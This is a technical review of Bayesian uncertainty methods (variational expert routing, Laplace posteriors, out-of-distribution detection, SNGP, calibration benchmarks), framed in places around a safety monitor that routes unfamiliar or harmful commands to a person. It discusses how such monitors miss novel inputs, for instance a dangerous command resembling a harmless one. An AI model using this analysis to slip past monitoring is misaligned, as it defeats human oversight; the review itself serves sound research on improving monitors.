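The router scores each expert by taking the dot product of a learned vector for that expert and the vector u that represents the current token. The K experts with the highest scores run. Li and Wicker tested three models. Granite has 3.3 billion parameters and runs 8 of 40 experts in each of its 32 layers. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters, with 2.7 billion active for each token, and runs 4 of 60 experts. DeepSeek-MoE has 16.4 billion parameters and runs 6 of 64 experts.

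The choice of experts is sensitive to noise. After random changes to Granite's token vectors, the old and new sets of experts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.42 (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either), which means about five of the eight experts stayed the same. The noise was larger than Li and Wicker suggest when they present this as brittleness under tiny disturbances. Its standard deviation in each of 1,536 coordinates was 1 percent of the average length of a token vector, which makes the whole noise vector about 39 percent of that length.

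### A Gaussian over the scores

There are about 77 million ways to pick 8 experts out of 40, too many for a distribution over sets. Li and Wicker instead treat the scores, s, as uncertain. A small network reads u and outputs a correction Δ to the ordinary scores s₀, along with a covariance matrix Σ. The approximate posterior is

q(s | u) = Normal(s₀ + Δ, Σ)

The prior is Normal(s₀, I), which is centred on the trained router's own scores and gives each score a variance of 1. Training maximises

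E_q[ln p(y | s, u)] − β KL(q(s | u) ‖ Normal(s₀, I))

where y is the correct answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. For N experts the penalty is

KL = ½(tr Σ + ‖Δ‖² − N − ln det Σ)

where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances. With β = 1 the objective would be the ordinary evidence lower bound. Li and Wicker typically used 0.01 or 0.1, so the result is a kind of cold posterior.

The covariances matter because similar experts tend to suit the same tokens. Suppose two experts' scores differ by 1 on average and each has a variance of 1. Their order flips in 24 percent of random draws if the scores are independent, but in only about 1 percent if their correlation is 0.9, because the scores then move together. Li and Wicker also tested a mean-field version.

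When the model answers a question, the software draws 35 sets of scores, converts each set into probabilities, averages them, and then keeps the top K experts. No more experts run than before, so the extra computation is only about 1 percent. But averaging first can change which experts are chosen. Suppose a layer keeps one expert out of three, and two draws give the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50). The middle expert has the highest average, though neither draw would have selected it. Li and Wicker acknowledge this bias and accept it to save computation. Averaging first also produces one prediction instead of 35, so there is no disagreement about the answer to measure.

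### A temperature for each token

The second design keeps the ordinary scores, and a small network outputs a temperature T for each token. The router divides the scores by T and draws K experts at random from the resulting probabilities. For two experts with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and a temperature of 5 gives 55 and 45 percent.

The prior is uniform over the N experts. The KL divergence from it is ln N minus the entropy of the routing probabilities, so the penalty falls as entropy rises. Li and Wicker found that the gradient of the entropy could be unstable, so they used −ln T as the penalty instead. Training can't differentiate through random draws, so it replaces them with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

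This design is only loosely Bayesian, because the network outputs a single temperature for each token and hence a single set of routing probabilities, which Li and Wicker describe as a point estimate. Training can also fail. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Li (2025) reports that the temperature often collapsed to low values, and the router then behaves like an ordinary one.

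### Calibration on familiar questions

Li and Wicker first adapted each model to a question set for three epochs (passes through the training data). They then froze the whole model and trained only the small routing networks for up to ten more epochs, in the ten layers most sensitive to noise. They tuned the settings on Granite and reused them for the other two models.

The table shows Granite's results on 500 four-option elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. Log loss is the negative of the log score, so lower is better. Dropout randomly switches off some of the router's inputs. The result for the ensemble of routers comes from Li's thesis.

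| Router | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.746 | 0.252 | 1.380 |
| Fixed routing temperature | 0.716 | 0.107 | 0.773 |
| Ensemble of ten routers | 0.738 | 0.071 | 0.660 |
| Learned temperature | 0.736 | 0.052 | 0.667 |
| SWAG | 0.736 | 0.041 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.734 | 0.037 | 0.650 |
| Gaussian, mean-field | 0.742 | 0.026 | 0.654 |
| Gaussian, full covariance | 0.740 | 0.015 | 0.652 |

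The ordinary model is a very weak baseline. Giving all four options equal probability yields a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. This model answered three quarters of the questions correctly, yet its log loss was 1.380, so it must have been extremely confident in many of its wrong answers. Almost any method that made its probabilities less extreme would have lowered that loss. It also did not get the extra epochs, which ended early if the log loss on held-out questions stopped improving.

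Granite's results do not establish a ranking among the better methods. With 500 questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy an ECE of about 0.016 if all its predictions fell into one bin, and usually more if they fell into several, so an ECE of 0.015 is about the lowest this test can give. Dropout's ECE also had a standard deviation of 0.028 between runs, and the last four methods in the table have nearly the same log loss.

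The methods differ more clearly on the other two models. On the same question set, Qwen had an ECE of 0.064 and a log loss of 0.982 with dropout, compared with 0.014 and 0.694 with the full-covariance router. The full-covariance router had the lowest ECE in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but its ECE was not always low. For DeepSeek on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, it was 0.146.

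Accuracy held up on the science questions but not on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the full-covariance router reduced Granite's ECE from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 0.550 to 0.494. Qwen's accuracy fell by about as much. A hospital would be unlikely to accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for better calibration.

### Posterior or useful noise

The location of the noise affected calibration more than its type. When Li and Wicker put the full-covariance router in Granite's last ten layers instead of the ten most sensitive ones, the ECE was 0.104. In the first ten layers it was 0.242, barely better than the ordinary router. Plain dropout in the sensitive layers did much better, with an ECE of 0.037.

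Other results suggest that noise itself is useful. In Granite without task-specific fine-tuning, sampling experts at a temperature of 0.3 in a single middle or late layer improved calibration and preserved accuracy. At the highest noise level in the main comparison, dropout produced more than half of the full-covariance router's gain in stability in all three models.

The most important missing comparison is with temperature scaling of the model's output, which divides the answer scores and leaves every answer unchanged. Li and Wicker's "Temp-Scale" baseline instead divides the routing scores and then draws experts at random, which is why Granite's accuracy fell to 0.716. Output temperature scaling often matched Bayesian adapters in the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, so it could plausibly do well here. Without that comparison, the drop from 0.252 to 0.015 is evidence that variational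 routing can correct severe overconfidence, but not that the correction requires a distribution over routing.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

To test detection, Li and Wicker trained Granite on OpenBookQA alone and measured how well various signals separated OpenBookQA questions from those in four other datasets. Routing entropy is the entropy of the routing probabilities, routing variance is the trace of Σ, and answer entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. All entries are AUROCs from Li's thesis.

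| Router and signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, routing entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Ordinary, answer entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| Gaussian, routing entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Gaussian, routing variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Gaussian, answer entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.756 |

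Routing variance improves on the ordinary model's answer entropy by only 0.038, from an average of 0.711. Li and Wicker emphasise its larger gain over routing entropy, nearly 0.1, but answer entropy is the more natural baseline. Routing entropy is a poor signal because a token can suit many experts equally well without being unusual.

With the Gaussian router, answer entropy does slightly better than the routing variance. The paper concludes that the variance is superior to "standard predictive entropy", but the thesis contradicts this for Granite. The new router may help detection mainly by improving the answer-entropy signal, from 0.711 to 0.756.

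Every signal stays near 0.61 on ARC-Easy. This may not matter much, because ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA both contain elementary science questions and the model may handle them about equally well. A monitor could face a more dangerous version of this problem if a new kind of harmful command closely resembles a familiar harmless one.

The trace adds up only the variances, so it does not capture correlations between experts, although Li and Wicker say it does. In the example with two experts, the trace is 2 whether their correlation is 0 or 0.9. Modelling correlations during training did not help much either. The variance from the mean-field router, which does not model them, had an average AUROC of 0.737, only 0.012 lower than that of the router that does.

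The learned temperature was useless as a signal on its own, with an average AUROC of 0.509. In the paper, the entropy of the routing probabilities in the same design had an average AUROC of 0.743, which Li and Wicker attribute to an interaction between the temperature and the scores. In the thesis, the corresponding entropy averages only 0.646, although the other routing figures match the paper's. The paper computes the entropy after dividing the scores by the temperature, which might explain the difference.

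### What the routing variance measures

A measure of missing knowledge should be high for tokens unlike the training data and should fall as similar data arrive. The training objective does not ensure either. Consider a single score, and suppose that moving it away from its best value raises the average loss like a parabola with curvature c. The variance that maximises the objective is then

σ² = β / (β + c)

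With β = 0.1, the variance is 1 if the score has no effect on the answer (c = 0) and 0.1 if c is 0.9. Ten times as much training data of the same kind would not change either value, because the penalty applies to every token and so grows as fast as the evidence. Bayes by Backprop applies the penalty only once, so a weight with prior variance 1 would have a variance of 1/(1 + nc) after n examples, which shrinks as n grows.

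The routing variance therefore measures how far the scores can move without making the answer worse. If several experts handle a routine command equally well, the variance for that command can be high even if the training data contain thousands of similar commands.

The variance may detect medical and legal questions for a different reason. The small network starts with a covariance close to the identity matrix for every token, and training narrows it where routing affects the answer. Medical terms might activate different parts of the network, so their variance could stay near its starting value. The variance would then be a rough detector of novelty, but only because of how the network generalises. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by training on 500 and then 5,000 questions from the same field. A true measure of missing data should keep falling, whereas the formula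 implies that the variance will level off.

According to Li's thesis, posteriors over the router's weights capture "true epistemic uncertainty", but Li raises the same objection as the paper, that they affect routing only indirectly.

### A posterior over the experts' weights

*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the posterior on the experts' weights and uses a Laplace approximation instead of variational inference. After ordinary training, this method measures the curvature of the loss at the trained weights and fits a Gaussian centered there. The Gaussian's inverse covariance is the curvature plus a constant from the prior. The posterior covers the second of the two layers in each expert, and the router stays deterministic.

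Here the amount of data matters, because each expert's curvature is a sum over the tokens the router sent it. Suppose the prior's constant is 1 and each token adds 0.01 to the curvature for some weight. The variance is then 0.5 in an expert that received 100 tokens and about 0.01 in one that received 10,000. A prediction's variance is the sum of contributions from the active experts, so it tends to be higher when the router chooses experts that have had little training. But if the router sends an unfamiliar command to well-trained experts, the prediction may still have low variance.

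On OpenBookQA, the method reduced the ECE from 0.161 to 0.058 for Qwen and from 0.164 to 0.059 for DeepSeek. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points for both models. A Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters came close, with ECEs of 0.064 and 0.068, while deep ensembles reached only 0.133 and 0.136. Li and Wicker's full-covariance router had ECEs of 0.014 and 0.054 on the same two base models, but they were fine-tuned differently, so these results do not show which approach is better.

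The gains did not extend to every benchmark. On MMLU, DeepSeek's ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.115, although Dialameh and colleagues write that their method had the best ECE on every benchmark for that model. They also list output temperature scaling as a baseline but report no figures for it in their main results.

The early layers mattered most in this method. Leaving the first quarter of Qwen's layers out of the posterior raised the ECE to 0.135, compared with 0.066 when the last quarter was left out. Li and Wicker found the opposite for routing, where treating the last ten layers worked better than treating the first ten.

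Dialameh and colleagues also trained on OpenBookQA alone and tested calibration on other question sets. Qwen's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.072 with their method and 0.298 without it. However, for every method and question set, the standard deviation of Qwen's ECE is identical to the one from the experiment that trained on that set directly. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so these figures are weak evidence about calibration on unfamiliar questions.

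### Choosing a robot's strategy

A posterior can also help choose between whole strategies. Xiang, Lu and Bar-Shalom (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Bayesian Expert Selection for Active Multi-Target Tracking*, simulated a robot that tracks three to six moving targets inside a building and can see only part of it at a time. The robot can explore, go after the target whose position is most uncertain, or follow each target it finds for a fixed time. It learned each strategy from a hand-written planner. A diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, carries out the chosen strategy.

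A frozen network converts the map and the estimated target positions into 512 features. For each strategy, a variational last layer uses these features to predict a reward for how well the tracking will go, with mean m and standard deviation σ. This layer is a linear regression with a Gaussian posterior over its weights. Each regression trains only on its own strategy's examples, and the KL penalty applies once to those examples. The variance can therefore be higher in situations where a strategy has little training data, if the frozen features distinguish those situations from familiar ones.

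The system picks the strategy with the highest m − kσ, where m is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and k = 1 in the main tests. For example, a strategy with a mean of −14.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 scores −15.0, so the system would instead pick one with a mean of −14.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores −14.6.

| How the system picks a strategy | Mean position error |
|---|---|
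| No explicit choice (base policy) | 521.6 |
| Ordinary softmax gate | 515.2 |
| Regression without uncertainty | 511.3 |
| Dropout, penalising uncertainty | 505.5 |
| Variational, ignoring uncertainty | 500.3 |
| Variational, favouring uncertainty | 491.0 |
| Variational, penalising uncertainty | 480.8 |

The ranking looks encouraging, but each figure is an average over only five episodes. The standard deviations were 107 for the best method and 140 for the base policy, so the standard errors are about 48 and 63, both larger than the difference of 41 between the means. All methods used the same fixed random seeds, so an episode-by-episode comparison might be clearer, but Xiang and colleagues report only averages.

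Their explanation also fits poorly with the finding that favouring uncertain strategies did better than ignoring uncertainty. If a high σ marks an unreliable prediction, it should have done worse. Always exploring with the hand-written planner gave an error of 481.8, almost the same as the best selector, although the planner took about eleven times as long per step. Xiang and colleagues measured how well the robot tracked its targets, not how often the rewards fell within the predicted ranges, so it remains unknown whether the selector's uncertainty is calibrated.

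## Would even an exact posterior be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs?

Many of the failures so far come from approximation, but even the exact posterior would not, in general, automatically be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Data can only count against functions that fit them badly. The prior determines how much the remaining functions differ where there are no data.

### Two possible functions

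*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a minimal example. Suppose only two functions, g and h, are possible, they differ at every input, and g generates data over a limited range of inputs. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on g, so the uncertainty vanishes at every input, including those outside that range.

This confidence is justified if g holds everywhere, but data from a limited range cannot show that it does. Network A in the opening example came to dominate predictions for new kinds of command in the same way.

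D'Angelo and Henning argue that a neural network's posterior is uncertain away from the data only if functions that fit the data but differ elsewhere have substantial prior probability. The network's ability to represent vastly more than two functions does not guarantee this, because their prior probability depends on both the architecture and the prior over the weights.

### How the architecture shapes uncertainty

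To rule out approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks. With suitable priors these become Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. In regression, the exact posterior then has a formula. With one training example at x and noise variance s², the variance at a new input x* is

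variance = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / (k(x, x) + s²)

The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the example.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), where the length scale l sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and observing an example reduces the variance only near that example. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, the kernel is proportional to ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. This kernel depends on the inputs' lengths and directions rather than the distance between them.

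The table compares the two kernels after training on one example at (1, 0), with l = 1, noise variance 0.02, and both kernels scaled to a prior variance of 1 at that example.

| New input | Distance from the example | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

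Variance rises with distance under the RBF kernel, but under the ReLU kernel the farthest input, (3, 0), has much less variance than (0, 1). This is because tripling the input to a ReLU network without biases triples its output, so learning the value at (1, 0) also determines the value at (3, 0). Every such network outputs zero at the origin, so there is no uncertainty there even before training. Bias terms weaken these effects but do not make the kernel a measure of distance.

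D'Angelo and Henning found the same contrast in small two-dimensional datasets. In one, the training points formed two concentric rings. With an RBF kernel, the posterior was uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. ReLU networks also solved the task, but their posterior was not uncertain in those regions. Monte Carlo runs on finite networks of moderate width gave similar patterns, so the problem is not limited to infinitely wide networks. Networks with cosine units behaved much more like the RBF kernel. The prior over the weights also mattered, since two priors for the same network both gave a good fit but very different uncertainty away from the data.

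Using a distance-based kernel for everything does not solve the problem. D'Angelo and Henning also ran exact Gaussian-process regression on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and tried to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.995 with the ReLU kernel and 0.979 or 0.990 with the distance-based RBF kernel, depending on the length scale. The two kernels performed about the same at detecting other digits. By pixel distance, some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than some familiar test images are, so no length scale separates all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

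Results from a larger network also suggest that better inference is not enough. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, long Monte Carlo runs detected photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for a method based on distances between features.

### Generalising well or staying uncertain

A prior improves generalisation by excluding implausible functions, but those functions may be the ones that would have disagreed on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this conflict by fitting two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from about two periods of a sine wave. One uses the RBF kernel, and the other uses a kernel that allows only periodic functions.

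The periodic kernel had about half the RBF kernel's squared error on held-out points (0.014 compared with 0.029) and gave the training data a higher probability. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range because it continued the wave indefinitely, while the RBF kernel became uncertain as soon as the data ended.

The periodic model's confident predictions beyond the data are correct if the wave continues and wrong if it stops. If it continues, flagging those inputs would cause needless alarms. A designer who selects priors by their fit to familiar data would choose the periodic kernel in either case.

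This trade-off does not always occur. On the digit pairs, the RBF kernel was slightly more accurate than the ReLU kernel (about 99.4 percent compared with 98.9 percent) and about equally good at detection. But the sine wave shows that selecting for accuracy can remove useful uncertainty without any sign of it in the test results.

### Weights that the data leave alone

An exact posterior can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping too much variety. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. On heavily pixelated photographs, a near-exact posterior average was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a single, ordinarily trained network. On clean photographs, the posterior average was more accurate than the single network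 by more than 5 percentage points.

The cause is easiest to see in images of handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the fit. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior, however many digits the network trains on. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes the weight to zero.

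Suppose a corner pixel lights up with value 3. Take a ReLU unit that receives a total input of 1 from the rest of the image, and let its corner weight have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's input then has mean 1 and standard deviation 3 across the posterior. Because ReLU cuts off negative values, the unit's average output rises from 1 to 1.76, and later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit. In the network trained with weight decay, the output stays at 1. A purely linear unit would also average 1, so the average predictions of Bayesian linear regression do not have this problem.

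Izmailov and colleagues proved a similar result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs. The two-weight monitor is an example, since the difference between its weights kept its prior variance. In images, random noise tends to break such relations, and the posterior averages performed much worse on it than on shifts and rotations, which mostly preserve them. On digits obscured by artificial fog, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90 percent accuracy.

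For an alarm, this is not clearly a failure, because the two-weight monitor's high variance for the unfamiliar command (1, −1) is what should send that command to a person. In their main experiments, Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the bad predictions came with high disagreement. Even so, a system that stopped whenever a corner pixel lit up would stop for many harmless changes.

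Their remedy, a prior called EmpCov, gives the first layer's weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs don't vary. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many shifted images, though they were still worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. But using such a prior assumes that new kinds of variation don't matter. If they do, the prior will have removed most of the disagreement that could have revealed the mistake.

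### The label and the origin of the input

Even an exact posterior with a sensible prior can have low uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence because the airplane happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats.

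More precise knowledge of the weights can make overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs worse. Suppose a monitor computes the log-odds of harm as wx, where x measures some feature of the command, and the posterior for w has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. If an unfamiliar command has x = 5, its log-odds have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Even log-odds of 7, three standard deviations below the mean, give a probability of harm of 0.999. Nearly every network in the posterior therefore gives the command a high probability of harm, whether or not the feature has anything to do with harm in this kind of command.

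By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on how likely that input is among unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar ones. An ordinary classifier models neither likelihood, because it learns only the probability of each label given the input.

The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Some familiar inputs are ambiguous and get high uncertainty. Li and colleagues used a classifier's uncertainty to separate ImageNet photographs that plausibly belong to several classes from photographs of unknown classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got about the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photographs, so detecting them was close to guessing.

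Li and colleagues then tested 14 image models on three unfamiliar datasets. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. When the score was the highest class probability, an average of 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images also passed. More than 60 percent passed when the score was entropy or either of two others based on the classifier's outputs.

Results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, about 95 percent of sentence pairs based on image captions passed as familiar, as did 83 to 88 percent of pairs from a question-answering dataset. The caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, in which case letting them through was right.

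### Distances between features

Instead of using uncertainty about the label, one can measure how far an input's features, taken from a late layer of the network, are from those of the training data. Li and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class centre scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. This method fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish the unfamiliar input from the training data.

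A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95 percent accurate. Its features for dogs, which were not in the training data, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, because the training task didn't require telling the two apart. The AUROC for detecting dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

For larger models, they estimated the unavoidable error by training a linear detector on features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a real system could not do. Even this detector made errors on the harder datasets. With the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, its error there (one minus the AUROC) was more than 5 percent. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated one unfamiliar dataset from the familiar data raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on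 average, but made detection worse on other datasets. One can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

### Does more data remove the disagreement?

Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement between plausible networks cannot measure unfamiliarity, because with unlimited familiar data the posterior collapses and the disagreement disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They apply this argument to both Bayesian networks and deep ensembles.

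To illustrate this, they froze the features of an image network and fitted a Bayesian last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

However, this collapse need not happen. The corner-pixel weights keep their prior variance even with unlimited data, and D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement can persist outside the region the data cover. The outcome depends on whether familiar data determine every weight that matters for the unfamiliar input. They usually do when the features are frozen and the last layer is small, but they may not in a whole network.

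More data can also improve the features. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained whole Bayesian networks on digits and used disagreement to detect images of clothing. The AUROC rose from 0.82 with 500 training examples to 0.94 with 5,000, so detection does not always get worse as data accumulate, at least in small training sets. However, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed disagreement collapse in large Bayesian networks, sometimes even with little training data, when one would expect it to be highest. The level of disagreement is therefore not a dependable guide to how much relevant data the network has had.

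### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

One way to give a classifier information about unfamiliar inputs is outlier exposure, which trains it to assign equal probability to every class on a collection of outside images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered or differently collected images of the known classes, because the network had learned to give uncertain predictions for many inputs it could have classified correctly.

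Another version adds an extra class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

One could instead model the distribution of the familiar inputs and flag improbable ones, but even a perfect model of that distribution need not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. Flagging inputs that are improbable under the correct familiar curve gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong curve centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because it assigns lower probability to higher numbers and the unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher. If the unfamiliar inputs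 had been centred on −2, the same wrong curve would have done very badly. The best detector therefore depends on the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, which a safety team usually doesn't know.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that making a safety decision may not require knowing where an input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs instead will reject unusual inputs that the network handles well and accept familiar ones that the network gets wrong.

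They also show how hard it is to say where unfamiliarity begins. As they brightened a set of photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80, 55 and finally 38 percent. No step is the natural boundary of the training distribution, though each prediction is still either right or wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions to aircraft that use cameras to land, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for testing the detection of both together.

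The reply applies quite well to the command monitor, because even a strange command is either harmful or harmless, whereas an airplane has no correct label in a cat-dog classifier. Uncertainty about the label is therefore the relevant kind, and the monitor does not fail when it lets through an unfamiliar command that it has classified correctly.

This reply changes what the posterior should estimate, but doesn't make the estimate accurate. Confidence in a label is a good estimate of the chance that the label is right only if the relation between features and labels still holds for the new input. In the example with the score wx, the posterior gives harm a probability above 0.999 whether or not that relation holds. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors on labelled test data, which is sound advice for kinds of input that someone has collected. But when an input belongs to a new class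 that none of the model's labels fits, every prediction is wrong, so the monitor has to detect unfamiliarity and the original objection still applies.

### Building distance into the prior

The other reply is to choose a model whose uncertainty does rise away from the data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give this a theoretical basis. They assume that nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs and look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. For a broad family of scoring rules, the answer is

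prediction = P(familiar) × model's prediction + P(unfamiliar) × equal probabilities

If a monitor gives a command a 0.99 chance of being harmless but the command has only a 0.2 chance of being familiar, the adjusted probability that it is harmless is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative, since real unfamiliar inputs often resemble familiar ones. The formula also needs the probability that the input is familiar, which an ordinary classifier does not supply.

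Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, uses distance from the training data as a substitute. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a distance-based kernel, and limits the size of the weights in earlier layers so that inputs far apart stay far apart in the features. In a two-dimensional test, the Gaussian-process layer alone was still overconfident, because the earlier layers had mapped unfamiliar points onto familiar ones. In their benchmarks, the combination detected unfamiliar inputs better than other single-network methods.

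Special training may not always be necessary for variance to grow with distance from the data. In a two-dimensional toy test with three clusters of points, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that it also grew for Bayesian methods applied to an ordinary trained network. However, the digit experiments showed that two dimensions are an easy case. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) points out that SNGP's uncertainty falls to zero with unlimited data, even for inputs far from all of it, because SNGP represents the Gaussian process with a finite set of random features.

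A suitable prior therefore answers part of the objection. It can make an exact posterior uncertain far from the data, but only by the measure of distance that the designers chose, and a good measure is difficult to choose for commands. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by one character from a command that deletes a whole disk, while two harmless scripts may share few words. A distance based on the text would treat the dangerous command as familiar and flag one of the harmless scripts. A distance based on what the commands do would work better, but the monitor would have to learn it from familiar commands. As with the cats and dogs, it might not learn the differences that matter for a new kind of harm.

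## How do these methods score in tests of calibration and of detecting unfamiliar inputs?

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many of these methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, and deep ensembles were generally among the methods that held up best. Tests from the past two years mostly confirm the advantage of ensembles. However, the same entropy score can work well for one kind of detection and hardly at all for another. A single network can also often achieve much of an ensemble's gain with different training or a better score.

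### Calibration on recordings from other laboratories

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine approximate Bayesian methods with ordinary networks on sleep recordings from rodents. The models labelled each four-second window of brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They were trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, with about 3.5 million labelled windows.

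The familiar test set had 36 more recordings from the same source. Another 50 recordings came from five unfamiliar cohorts, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories and rats. Some of these cohorts also differed in equipment, the type of signal recorded and how people labelled the sleep stages. Because several things changed at once, as they would in real use, the test cannot show which change made the results worse.

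Sørensen and colleagues used two network designs, each with about a million weights. U-Sleep is a convolutional network adapted from human sleep research, and CNN-GRU adds a layer that carries information from one window to the next. The deep ensembles had ten members, and the sampling methods drew 30 networks from each approximate posterior. The baselines were a single network and the same network with temperature scaling.

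The table lists results for U-Sleep first and CNN-GRU second. SWA averages the weights that one network passes through late in training, so the result is still a single network. SWAG fits a Gaussian around that average.

| Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, foreign | Log score, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.017 / 0.015 | 0.077 / 0.071 | −0.481 / −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.016 / 0.015 | 0.072 / 0.071 | −0.460 / −0.396 |
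| SWA | 0.014 / 0.016 | 0.063 / 0.071 | −0.435 / −0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.016 / 0.020 | 0.055 / 0.070 | −0.376 / −0.361 |
| Mean-field | 0.073 / 0.038 | 0.100 / 0.082 | −0.415 / −0.390 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.021 / 0.014 | 0.047 / 0.066 | −0.299 / −0.347 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.017 / 0.020 | 0.048 / 0.072 | −0.311 / −0.352 |

A single network's expected calibration error (ECE) more than quadruples on the foreign cohorts. Temperature scaling barely reduces the error there, because it fits its one constant on familiar recordings. Ovadia and colleagues had found the same.

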